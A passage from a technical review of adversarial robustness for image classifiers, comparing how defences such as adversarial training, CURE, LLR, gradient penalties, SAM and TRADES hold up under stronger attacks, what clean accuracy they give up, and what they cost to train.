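Mixed training also complicates early stopping. On the WideResNet-34-20 trained with Muon, ℓ∞ accuracy fell only from 40.0% to 37.9% between the best and last checkpoints, but ℓ1 accuracy fell from 47.7% to 11.1%. Someone who monitored only ℓ∞ accuracy would have missed most of the loss in robustness. Yan and colleagues recommend choosing the checkpoint by accuracy against all the attacks together, but they chose their own by ℓ∞ accuracy alone, which distorts some of their comparisons. For example, after ℓ1 training with SGD on the WideResNet-34-10, the checkpoint they chose as best had 33.3% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, while the last one had 51.0%.

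## Which defences hold under stronger and adaptive attacks

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks that test it, and attacks chosen by others have often been stronger. The accuracies in the previous sections are therefore not equally reliable. Some were measured with attacks aimed at every wrong class in turn, and others with a single run of PGD-20.

### What an attacker can adapt

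Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, describe three common ways to adapt an attack to a particular defence. The attacker can tune the attack's settings, replace parts of the network that hinder the attack, or change the loss it maximises.

Adversarial training, gradient and curvature penalties, and SAM act only during training. The trained network is an ordinary one that always gives the same output for the same image, so the attacker has no filter to bypass and no random noise to average out. The attacker's remaining choices are the loss, the step size, the number of steps and restarts, and whether to use gradients.

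Defences that process the image at test time can be attacked in more ways. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and decompress an image before classifying it. One compression model, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its own gradients, but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that replaced those gradients with an approximation. The high-realism version of another model, CRDR, stayed robust. Attacks that used CRDR's true gradients were usually the strongest or close to it, which suggests that its robustness did not come merely from masking gradients.

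The choice of loss for the attack can matter just as much when a network has no special component at test time. Croce and Hein attacked one such network from a 2020 paper that had replaced the usual cross-entropy loss in training. Its accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 0.00% under targeted APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which does not depend on the scale of the scores. Another network's accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack and 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Its cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and dividing all its scores by a constant made PGD work again.

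### How later attacks overturned published results

According to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on defences for document-retrieval systems, a 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a single conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and tailored attacks broke them. By contrast, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that adversarial training had resisted every attack tried on it.

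Two years later, many researchers were already running adaptive attacks on their own defences, but those attacks were often too weak. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, even though each defence had been tested against adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all of them, and Yao and colleagues counted nine different losses that the thirteen attacks needed.

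Croce and Hein's AutoAttack study, also from 2020, used one fixed procedure to attack more than 50 networks from 35 papers. Of the 49 deterministic networks, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their papers reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them and 30 percentage points for eight. Because every network was tested the same way, the results allow a fairer comparison between defences than the original papers do.

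New forms of adversarial training were among the worst failures. Five networks from four papers on such variants lost between 23 and 40 points, and all five were less robust than Mądry and colleagues' original network. Training on perturbed images therefore does not guarantee robustness. Training on strong attacks such as PGD has the good record.

### CURE, LLR and standard adversarial training re-tested

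Croce and Hein included both of the CURE networks, the local linearity (LLR) network of Qin and colleagues, and several networks with standard adversarial training. One of these was a ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues released in 2019 with a software library. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255:

| Training | Network | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Change in points |
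|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 33.70% | −2.60 |
| CURE | WideResNet-28-10 | 41.4% | 38.50% | −2.90 |
| LLR | WideResNet-40-8 | 52.81% | 52.84% | +0.03 |
| Adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 47.04% | 44.04% | −3.00 |
| Adversarial (Engstrom and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | 53.29% | 49.25% | −4.04 |
| Adversarial, early-stopped (Rice and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-20 | 58% | 53.42% | −4.58 |

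CURE lost about as much robust accuracy under AutoAttack as standard adversarial training did, so the re-test does not show that CURE is unusually fragile. But it does weaken the claim that CURE matches adversarial training. CURE's wide network was 4.4 points behind Mądry and colleagues' network in the CURE paper and is 5.5 points behind under AutoAttack. (The CURE paper used the 2017 figure of 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network; the 47.04% in the table is the reported figure that Croce and Hein used for the public version.) CURE is almost 15 points behind the early-stopped network, which is larger.

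LLR was the only one of the 49 whose result did not fall under AutoAttack. Qin and colleagues' own attack had used 36,000 steps per image, compared with at most 1,900 in total for AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks. The LLR network scored only 0.6 points below the early-stopped adversarially trained network, even though the latter was much wider.

The result for LLR on ImageNet is less certain. Qin and colleagues did not test it with targeted attacks, and Croce and Hein's study did not include the network. Engstrom and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet network scored 32.0% under untargeted APGD with the DLR loss, but 27.7% under the targeted version. A similar drop would lower LLR's 47.0% to about 43%, though LLR's network could lose more or less.

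These re-tests used networks that the original researchers had trained, so they confirm that robust CURE and LLR networks exist, but not that the training methods reliably produce them. Ma and colleagues' failed attempts put that reliability in doubt.

### What CURE's own checks could miss

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested for gradient masking. Their wide CURE network scored 41.4% under PGD-20, and its accuracy fell only to 41.1% with 40 or 100 steps. It scored 44.5% under SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates the slope of the loss by comparing its values at randomly chosen nearby points. On a batch of 1,000 images, PGD and SPSA reached similar losses on all but a few. The researchers concluded that CURE made the network robust rather than hiding its gradients.

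The claims about masking were largely right, but the checks did not show that 41.1% was close to the true robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced the figure to 38.50%, so adversarial examples existed for at least another 2.6% of the test images.

Taking more steps helps only if the attack is heading in a useful direction. Suppose a single number x between −1 and 1 describes the perturbation, and x = 0 is the clean image. The correct class has a score of 2 everywhere, and two wrong classes have the scores

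$$z_A = 1+0.6x, \qquad z_B = -1-3.5x .$$

Class B scores higher than the correct class when x is below about −0.86, so an adversarial example exists there. But the gradient of the cross-entropy loss weights each wrong class by its probability, and at x = 0, class A is 7.4 times as probable as class B. This outweighs B's steeper slope, so the attack moves right. It ends at x = 1, where A's score is 1.6 and the network is still correct. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 doesn't help, and an attack that estimates the slope of the loss without gradients also moves right.

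An attack aimed at class B moves left and succeeds. Random restarts also work here, because any start left of about −0.06, which is 47% of the range, leads to the adversarial example. On a real image with thousands of pixel values, useful starting points may be much rarer.

SPSA was also a weaker attack on CURE than PGD-100, leaving accuracy 3.4 points higher. This is evidence against severe gradient masking, which can make a gradient-free attack stronger than a gradient-based one. But it provides little evidence about whether a stronger gradient-based attack exists. The image-by-image comparison has a similar limitation, because two attacks can reach the same loss on an image and both miss a perturbation that would raise it further.

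In Croce and Hein's detailed results, changing the loss and targeting specific classes lowered the wide CURE network's accuracy more than changing the step size or momentum. They ran PGD on cross-entropy with 100 steps and five restarts, using three step sizes, with and without momentum, and accuracy stayed between 41.58% and 42.33%. APGD on cross-entropy, which adjusts its own step size, gave 41.59%. Switching to the DLR loss lowered this to 40.29%, and targeting the nine wrong classes lowered it to 38.50%. FAB and Square Attack fooled the network on no further images.

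The same results help to distinguish an incomplete attack from real gradient masking. The last network in this table used feature scattering, one of the failed variants of adversarial training:

| Training | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, WideResNet-28-10 | 41.72% | 38.50% | 47.69% |
| LLR | 55.70% | 52.85% | 60.01% |
| Adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% |
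| Adversarial, early-stopped (Rice and colleagues) | 57.00% | 53.43% | 61.37% |
| Feature scattering | 64.42% | 37.29% | 59.12% |

For the feature-scattering network, changing the loss lowered accuracy by 27 points, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, beat the cross-entropy attack. The strength of PGD on cross-entropy also depended on step size, with accuracy at 67.38% for steps of ε/10 but only 57.31% for steps of 2ε. Croce and Hein suggest that ordinary gradient ascent works badly on the loss of networks like this, and that very large steps do better because they act more like a random search.

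CURE and LLR show none of these signs. Changing the loss lowered their accuracy by about three points, slightly less than it did for the early-stopped adversarially trained network. Square Attack was weaker than either gradient-based attack. Their robustness is real, though PGD on cross-entropy overestimates it.

### Masking checks on the gradient-norm penalty

The gradient-norm penalty needs careful testing because earlier defences with small gradients turned out to rely on gradient masking. In 2020, Chan and colleagues proposed a related method that regularises the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, and reported 15.5% robust accuracy. Croce and Hein retrained the network with the released code and measured 0.26%.

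Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore tested their gradient-penalised Swin transformer in several ways, all on ImageNet at 4/255:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD-100 with steps along the ℓ2 gradient direction | 65% |
| PGD-100 examples made for the adversarially trained network | 63.59% |
| PGD-100 on the penalised network itself | 54% |
| AutoAttack | 51.58% |

The second row is a transfer attack, which uses adversarial examples made with another network's gradients. If the penalised network's gradients were misleading, these examples might have worked better than those made with its own, but they worked considerably worse. The first row also tests for misleading gradients. Its attack keeps the ℓ∞ limit but omits the sign step that suits this norm, and it was weaker, as expected.

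Doubling the number of iterations in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised its success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. An extended version that included untargeted APGD-DLR and untargeted FAB raised it by only 0.08 points and took more than five times as long. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation radius grew, and both the loss and the accuracy levelled off as the number of PGD steps increased.

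The penalty shrinks the cross-entropy gradient, so the most relevant evidence comes from the attacks in AutoAttack that do not depend on that gradient. These attacks lowered accuracy by only about two and a half points from the PGD-100 result. If the penalty had only flattened the cross-entropy loss, they should have lowered accuracy sharply, as APGD-DLR did for SOAR.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, switching from 50-step PGD to AutoAttack had a larger effect, lowering the penalised network's accuracy by 7.1 points and the adversarially trained network's by 6.8. PGD therefore overestimated the robustness of both by nearly the same amount, and the penalised network has no obvious extra vulnerability to changes in the attack's loss.

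At random points in the allowed set, the penalised Swin network's loss departed from linearity more than twice as much as the adversarially trained network's, on a squared-error measure (1.86 × 10⁻⁵ against 0.82 × 10⁻⁵). Both figures are far below the ordinary network's 3.55 × 10⁻³. Still, an attacker who knows that training controlled the gradient only at the clean image has reason to start the search further from that image. Testing with many random starts, as in Qin and colleagues' evaluation of LLR, would usefully add to the checks so far.

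These checks are much broader than CURE's, but the method's developers ran all of them, and the field's history is a good reason to want independent confirmation.

### SAM on clean images at standard radii

The image results for SAM described earlier all use radii well below the standard ones, but they still limit how accurate SAM can be at 8/255. Every perturbation within 2/255 is also within 8/255, so an image that an attacker can get misclassified at the smaller radius cannot be robust at the larger one. Wei and colleagues measured 6.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 2/255, so that network's robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 6.5%. Croce and Hein measured 18.95% at 8/255 under AutoAttack for a PreActResNet-18 that Rice and colleagues had adversarially trained on the same dataset.

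SAM's true accuracy at 8/255 is probably much lower than 6.5%. If each further doubling of the radius cut accuracy by the same proportion as the step from 1/255 to 2/255, about 0.3% would be left at 8/255. This extrapolates from only two measurements, but even 6.5%, the strict upper limit, is too low for SAM to replace adversarial training at the standard radius on that dataset.

For CIFAR-10, the same argument gives a very loose limit of 56.4%, the accuracy of the SAM network with ρ = 0.4 at 1/255.

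Wei and colleagues proposed SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training "under certain requirements", and Zhang and colleagues suggested it for cases where accuracy matters more than robustness. Both recommendations also depend on the attacker being limited to very small perturbations. SAM alone would give little protection against the usual attacks at 8/255.

### Automated searches for stronger attacks

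AutoAttack is a fixed test, and later work has tried to improve on it without designing each attack by hand. Yao and colleagues built a tool that searches through combinations of attacks, losses and changes to the network.

1. Run APGD on cross-entropy against versions of the network with individual parts removed or replaced, and keep the version that gives the most successful attack on the original.
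2. Try many combinations of attack, settings and loss on a small sample of images, using earlier results to choose the next settings.
3. Keep the best quarter of the candidates, double the sample and test them again, until one is left or the sample includes every image.
4. Set aside the images that the best attack fooled, and search for another attack on the rest.

The tool was compared with AutoAttack on 24 varied defences. On ten of them, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% additional adversarial examples. On the other fourteen, its attacks were about as strong or slightly stronger. The search still includes older and weaker attacks because they occasionally succeed where stronger ones fail, for example by evading a detector that looks for strong perturbations.

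The result only partly contradicts Tramèr and colleagues' view that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The tool recombines known techniques quickly, but Yao and colleagues accept that inventing a new kind of attack still requires an expert. They also assume an attacker who knows how the network runs but not how it was trained. Against a defence that acts only during training, a human attacker might exploit knowledge of that training. The largest gain, 50.8%, is a poor predictor of the gain against such defences, because they have no special components for the tool's first step to remove.

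*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) automates the choice of which attacks to combine and how many steps to give each one. Its algorithm repeatedly adds the attack that fools the most additional images per step. For example, it adds an attack that fools four more images in 20 steps before one that fools ten more in 100. The resulting combination is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best success rate possible within the same number of steps, but only on the network used to build it.

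They built one combination for ℓ∞ attacks and one for ℓ2 attacks, each using an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and ran them without further tuning on 45 leading RobustBench defences. The new combinations matched or beat the existing ones, including AutoAttack, in all but one case, and in 29 cases they lowered robust accuracy below the best estimate then available. Adversarially trained models dominate the top of that leaderboard, so their AutoAttack scores are also somewhat too high. The problem remains, as the second-placed CIFAR-10 entry described earlier loses about two points under a stronger evaluation.

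Recent work also confirms that cross-entropy attacks can fail on standard architectures. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked ResNet-20 networks for reading marks on ballots, including at a radius of 255/255. At that radius an attacker can replace the whole image, so robust accuracy should be zero. A PGD variant with momentum left one network with 16% robust accuracy, and gradient masking affected all the multi-step attacks on cross-entropy. The paper therefore refined APGD rather than adding more attacks of the same kind, since similar attacks can share a weakness.

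### Verdict on each method

In the table below, "broken" means a better attack removed most of the claimed robustness, and "weaker than reported" means it removed only a few points.

| Method | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | Weaker than reported, but holds | Independent AutoAttack tests lowered the CIFAR-10 results above by 3.0 to 4.6 points |
| LLR | Holds on CIFAR-10 | An independent AutoAttack test matched the reported result; the ImageNet result lacks a targeted test |
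| CURE | Weaker than reported, but holds | Independent AutoAttack tests lowered its two results by 2.6 and 2.9 points |
| SOAR | Broken at 8/255 | Most of its robust accuracy disappeared when its developers switched to APGD-DLR |
| Gradient-norm penalty with smooth activations | Holds so far, not independently confirmed | AutoAttack and masking checks by its proposers |
| SAM on clean images | Holds only at small radii | AutoAttack at an ℓ2 radius of 32/255; at most 6.5% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 |
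| Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) | Holds | AutoAttack tests by two groups that did not develop it |

SOAR's failure is evidence against its specific penalty more than against curvature penalties in general, since CURE and LLR passed the kind of test that SOAR failed. SOAR also kept some robustness, so "broken" applies to its claim to beat adversarial training at the standard radius.

AWP and the other optimiser-based methods from the previous section get most of their robustness from the adversarial examples they train on, and it is an open question whether the extra gain is real. The evidence is strongest for AWP. For S2O, it comes from the developers' own AutoAttack tests. Muon's lead over SGD on convolutional networks is the least certain.

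## How much clean accuracy each method gives up

At the standard radii, the robust networks described so far are less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks. Robustness itself could require this drop in accuracy, in which case no training method could avoid it. Or the drop could come from training on attacked images, which differ from the images in the clean test. That would favour gradient penalties, curvature penalties and SAM, which train mostly or entirely on clean images.

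### Two problems in which the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict for every classifier. Zhang and colleagues later used the same problem to analyse SAM. It has one robust feature that is right with probability p and many weak features that each lean towards the label by η on average. With 3,072 weak features and η = 0.054, the average of the weak features points to the right label more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, here 0.108, can reverse the mean of every weak feature at once.

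The theorem states that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy against this attacker of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With p = 0.95, the factor in front of δ is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the robust feature gets 95% for both clean and robust accuracy.

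The factor of 19 arises because the classifier cannot distinguish two situations. In the first, an example's robust feature is right and an attacker has reversed its weak features. In the second, the example is clean but belongs to the other class, and its robust feature is wrong. The classifier must predict the same class in both situations, and that prediction is right in only one. The first situation covers 95% of attacked examples and the second covers 5% of clean ones, so each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers robust accuracy by 19 points. More training data would not help, because the trade-off comes from the data distribution.

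*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler example. Inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes has 100% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, because an attacker can push every input into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% accuracy with or without an attack.

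### Whether real images are like this

In both problems, the attacker can make an example of one class look like an example of the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether the same is true of real images. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class:

| Images | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual attack radius |
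|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

(They left out a handful of duplicate and very noisy images from the last two datasets.)

If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust up to radius r. It picks the class that contains the image nearest to the input. Suppose the classes in CIFAR-10 are 0.212 apart. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.212 from any other. An attack of the usual size, 0.031, can move the image at most 0.031 from its own class and leaves it at least 0.181 from any other, so the classifier still picks the right class. It would withstand any attack smaller than 0.106, which is more than three times the usual size. Yang and colleagues concluded that the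 trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification.

Their proof shows that such a classifier exists but not how to train one, because the construction requires knowing every possible image in each class. Yang and colleagues got a standard WideResNet to reach 100.00% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, but only by training it with access to the test images. This shows that the architecture can represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images.

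The measured distances also cover only images in the dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues found that an attack at 8/255 can turn some CIFAR-10 images into recognisable pictures of something else, so a picture that looks like another class can lie within the radius even when no training image of that class does. A network that keeps the original label on such a picture passes the robustness test but would misclassify the picture if it appeared as a clean image. Some of the trade-off may therefore be unavoidable on CIFAR-10, though for only a small share of images.

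*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) raises a related objection to the theorem, using a version with one weak feature, p = 0.9 and η = 3. If an input of class +1 has a robust feature of 1 and a weak feature of 3, and an attacker moves the weak feature to −3, class −1 becomes about seven million times as likely as class +1, so changing the answer is correct. The paper doesn't count this as a proper adversarial example, but notes that other definitions may lead to other conclusions. Standard benchmarks count every perturbation within the radius, so the conflict still affects their scores.

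### Accuracy lost between training and test images

Yang and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks can be both accurate and robust on their training images. Their CIFAR-10 network had 99.84% clean accuracy and about 93% robust accuracy on those images, but only 83.51% and 43.51% on the test images. This suggests that the main difficulty is getting both properties to generalise to new images. Training ran for 120 epochs, so robust overfitting probably widened the gap.

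If so, methods that improve generalisation should be able to raise both clean and robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy from 85.55% to 86.43% and robust accuracy from 46.63% to 49.01%. On SVHN, the gains were larger, at 2.3 and 8.0 points. But with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points while robust accuracy fell slightly. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

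### How TRADES sets the balance

TRADES, the variant of adversarial training from the 2019 paper by Zhang, Xing and colleagues, lets the user choose how much clean accuracy to give up. It starts from an exact division of the robust error:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error is the share of images that the network gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary. Neither share is differentiable, so TRADES replaces each with a loss:

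$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here f(x) is the network's predicted probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second is a stability term, which compares the predictions before and after the attack. It does not use the correct label, so unlabelled images can contribute to it. The weight β (1/λ in the paper) sets how much the stability term counts.

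The search for δ uses PGD, but it maximises the difference between the predictions on the clean and perturbed images instead of the loss on the correct label. At the clean image, the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero, so the search starts from a copy with a tiny amount of random noise added.

In the striped example, a very small β leads to the classifier that is perfect on clean inputs, and a very large β leads to the constant one. On CIFAR-10 the change is more gradual. These results are for a ResNet-18 under PGD-20 at a radius of 0.031:

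| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 gains more than six points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. The gain per point lost falls to about two points between β = 1 and 2, and to only a third of a point between 4 and 5. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

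A higher β does not always lower clean accuracy. When Yang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 3 on a WideResNet-40-10, clean accuracy rose from 84.96% to 85.55% and robust accuracy from 43.66% to 46.63%. They ran each experiment only once, so the small rise in clean accuracy may be noise.

TRADES does not clearly balance clean and robust accuracy better than plain adversarial training does. On RobustBench, the original TRADES network has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network has 85.34% and 53.42%, helped by being twice as wide.

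### Comparing methods at the same radius

Adversarial training appears to give up more clean accuracy when the training radius is much larger than the test radius. Most of the comparisons between SAM and adversarial training described earlier have this mismatch. The 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues also includes a fairer test on CIFAR-100, with adversarial training at several small radii. The paper doesn't give the attack radius for these AutoAttack results, but the SGD and SAM figures match its results for an ℓ2 radius of 32/255.

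| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 32/255 | 72.5% | 57.2% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 64/255 | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 128/255 | 64.2% | 57.5% |

Raising the training radius from 16/255 to 128/255 lowered clean accuracy by ten points and did not improve accuracy under attack in this test. The network trained at the largest radius kept 90% of its correct answers under attack, compared with 78% for the one trained at the smallest, but it had fewer correct answers to begin with. The extra robustness would help only under larger attacks.

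SAM with ρ = 0.5 is 3.5 points more accurate on clean images than adversarial training at 16/255, but 27.8 points less accurate under attack. Zhang and colleagues recommend SAM to users who put accuracy first, partly because they think adversarial training loses too much accuracy for practical use. That reason is much less convincing at 16/255, where adversarial training loses 2.2 points compared with SGD, than at 128/255, where it loses 12.3.

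Their recommendation makes sense if attacks are rare. If a share q of inputs carries an attack of this size, overall accuracy is 77.8 − 47.7q for SAM and 74.3 − 16.4q for adversarial training. SAM is therefore more accurate as long as fewer than about 11% of inputs are attacked. If a mistake on an attacked input does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 1.2%.

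SAM compares better in semantic segmentation, where the network labels every pixel. The usual score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes. On the Stanford background dataset, SAM with ρ = 0.02 scored 64.8% on clean images and 58.7% under PGD-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. Adversarial training at that radius scored 59.9% and 59.0%, almost five points lower than SAM on clean images and 0.3 higher under attack. But the ordinary network already scored 57.3% under this attack, so there was little to gain. On the VOC2012 dataset, the same attack cut the ordinary network's score from 66.9% to 37.7%. Adversarial training at 1/255 scored 50.2% under it, about ten points more than the best SAM network, but almost 18 points less than that network on clean images.

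### Clean and robust accuracy side by side

The table below lists the main results for each method. Only rows within the same group are comparable, because the groups differ in images, network, radius or attack.

| Test | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10**, WideResNet-40-10, ℓ∞ 0.031, PGD-10 | Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% |
| | Gradient penalty | 80.74% | 21.32% |
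| | LLR | 91.44% | 22.05% |
| | Adversarial | 83.51% | 43.51% |
| | TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% |
| **CIFAR-10**, WideResNet, ℓ∞ 8/255, PGD-20 | Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| **CIFAR-10**, WideResNet-34-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, AutoAttack | Adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| | TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| | AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% |
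| **CIFAR-10**, WideResNet-34-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, probably AutoAttack | Adversarial with SGD | 80.0% | 44.1% |
| | Adversarial with SAM | 80.5% | 46.1% |
| | Adversarial with Muon | 83.2% | 46.7% |
| **ImageNet**, Swin-B, ℓ∞ 4/255, AutoAttack | Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% |
| | Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% |
| | Adversarial | 77.20% | 56.12% |
| **CIFAR-100**, ResNet-18, ℓ2 0.2, PGD | Ordinary | 77.4% | 16.1% |
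| | Gradient penalty | 77.2% | 38.1% |
| | CURE | 76.5% | 39.0% |
| | Low curvature and gradient penalty | 77.3% | 42.7% |
| | Adversarial | 77.0% | 45.0% |
| **CIFAR-100**, PreActResNet-18, ℓ2 32/255, AutoAttack | Ordinary | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| | SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| | Adversarial, ℓ2 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |

Methods that avoid training on attacked images still lose clean accuracy at standard radii. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 13.1 points with the gradient penalty, compared with 10.3 for adversarial training in the same test. It fell by 11.5 points with CURE, compared with 7.3 for adversarial training. Adversarial training also gave more robustness in both tests. On ImageNet, the losses were similar, at 6.4 points for the gradient penalty and 7.0 for adversarial training.

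In the first group, LLR kept far more clean accuracy than adversarial training but was only half as robust. Yang and colleagues used their own implementation of LLR, which performed much worse under attack than the LLR network on RobustBench. The RobustBench network has 86.28% clean and 52.84% robust accuracy, which is close to the balance TRADES reaches, so Yang and colleagues' version probably kept more clean accuracy because it used a weaker penalty.

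At an ℓ2 radius of 0.2 on CIFAR-100, every method lost less than one point of clean accuracy, partly because Srinivas and colleagues chose penalties that left it almost intact. Still, adversarial training lost only 0.4 points. Across these tests, the size of the attack a network has to resist predicts the drop in clean accuracy better than whether its training used attacked images. SAM is the only method in the table that raised clean accuracy, but it was much less robust than adversarial training in its group.

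### Narrowing the gap

Extra training data has done the most to narrow the clean-accuracy gap between robust and ordinary networks on CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) trained a robust network of the same size with 100 million synthetic images and reached 87.50% clean and 63.38% robust accuracy. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used only 20 million images, from better generators, and reached 92.44% and 67.31%. This reduced the gap from 7.3 points to 2.3. The leading network, from 2024, reaches 93.68% clean accuracy.

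These comparisons probably understate the remaining gap, because the ordinary network did not train on the synthetic images, which might have improved it too. Tsipras and colleagues showed that the gap depends on the amount of training data. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but the ordinary network overtook the robust one as they added more. A fair test would train both networks on the same synthetic images, but the leaderboard has no such pair.

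Larger networks improve robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. With 100 million synthetic images, the 2021 paper reached 87.35% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy on a PreActResNet-18. On the larger WideResNet-70-16 it reached 88.74% and 66.10%, a gain of 1.4 points on clean images and 7.6 under attack. Changing the activation function can improve both, as Yu and colleagues' tuned version of Swish did.

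Another approach is to train one network for accuracy and another for robustness, then combine their predictions. Two RobustBench entries from 2024 pair a ResNet-152 with a robust WideResNet-70-16. Their clean accuracies are 95.19% and 95.23%, above the ordinary WideResNet-28-10, and their robust accuracies are 69.71% and 68.06%. A single WideResNet-70-16 trained with the same number of synthetic images has 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy. Compared with this single network, the first pair gains almost two points of clean accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy, but it has to run both of its networks on every image.

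*Generalist++*, a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues, averages networks trained against different norms. It can also separate clean from adversarial training without needing two networks at test time. The version with two copies of the network was first published in 2023.

1. Update one copy of the network on a batch of clean images and the other on attacked versions of the same images. Each copy can have its own optimiser and learning rate.
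2. Keep a running average of the weights. At each step, it consists of 99.9% of the previous average and 0.1% of a weighted mix of the two copies.
3. Once the copies are good enough to be worth averaging, load the average into both at regular intervals and continue training.

With plain gradient descent and a shared learning rate, restarting the copies from their average after every step would amount to training one network on a weighted sum of the clean and adversarial losses. Averaging less often lets each copy make progress on its own task before the next merge. Wang and colleagues report that the method balances clean and robust accuracy better than earlier variants of adversarial training, without a larger network or a special loss. Adding a third copy lets the method handle clean images, ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 attacks together.

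## What each method costs to train

The computation a training run needs depends mainly on how often the network processes each image. Ordinary training takes two passes per batch. Each attack step in adversarial training adds two more, so training with K steps takes 2(K + 1) passes. PGD-10 takes 22 passes, 11 times as many as ordinary training.

### Counting passes for the penalties

Passes are harder to count for penalties on the input gradient, because the weight update has to differentiate a gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five for theirs. Two compute the loss and the input gradient, which leaves about three for backpropagating through those two.

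CURE compares the input gradients at the original image and at a slightly shifted one. The same rule gives it about ten passes:

1. A forward and a backward pass at the original image give the loss, the gradient and the direction of the shift (two passes).
2. A forward and a backward pass at the shifted image give the other gradient (two passes).
3. The weight update differentiates the squared difference between the gradients, at about three passes for each (six passes).

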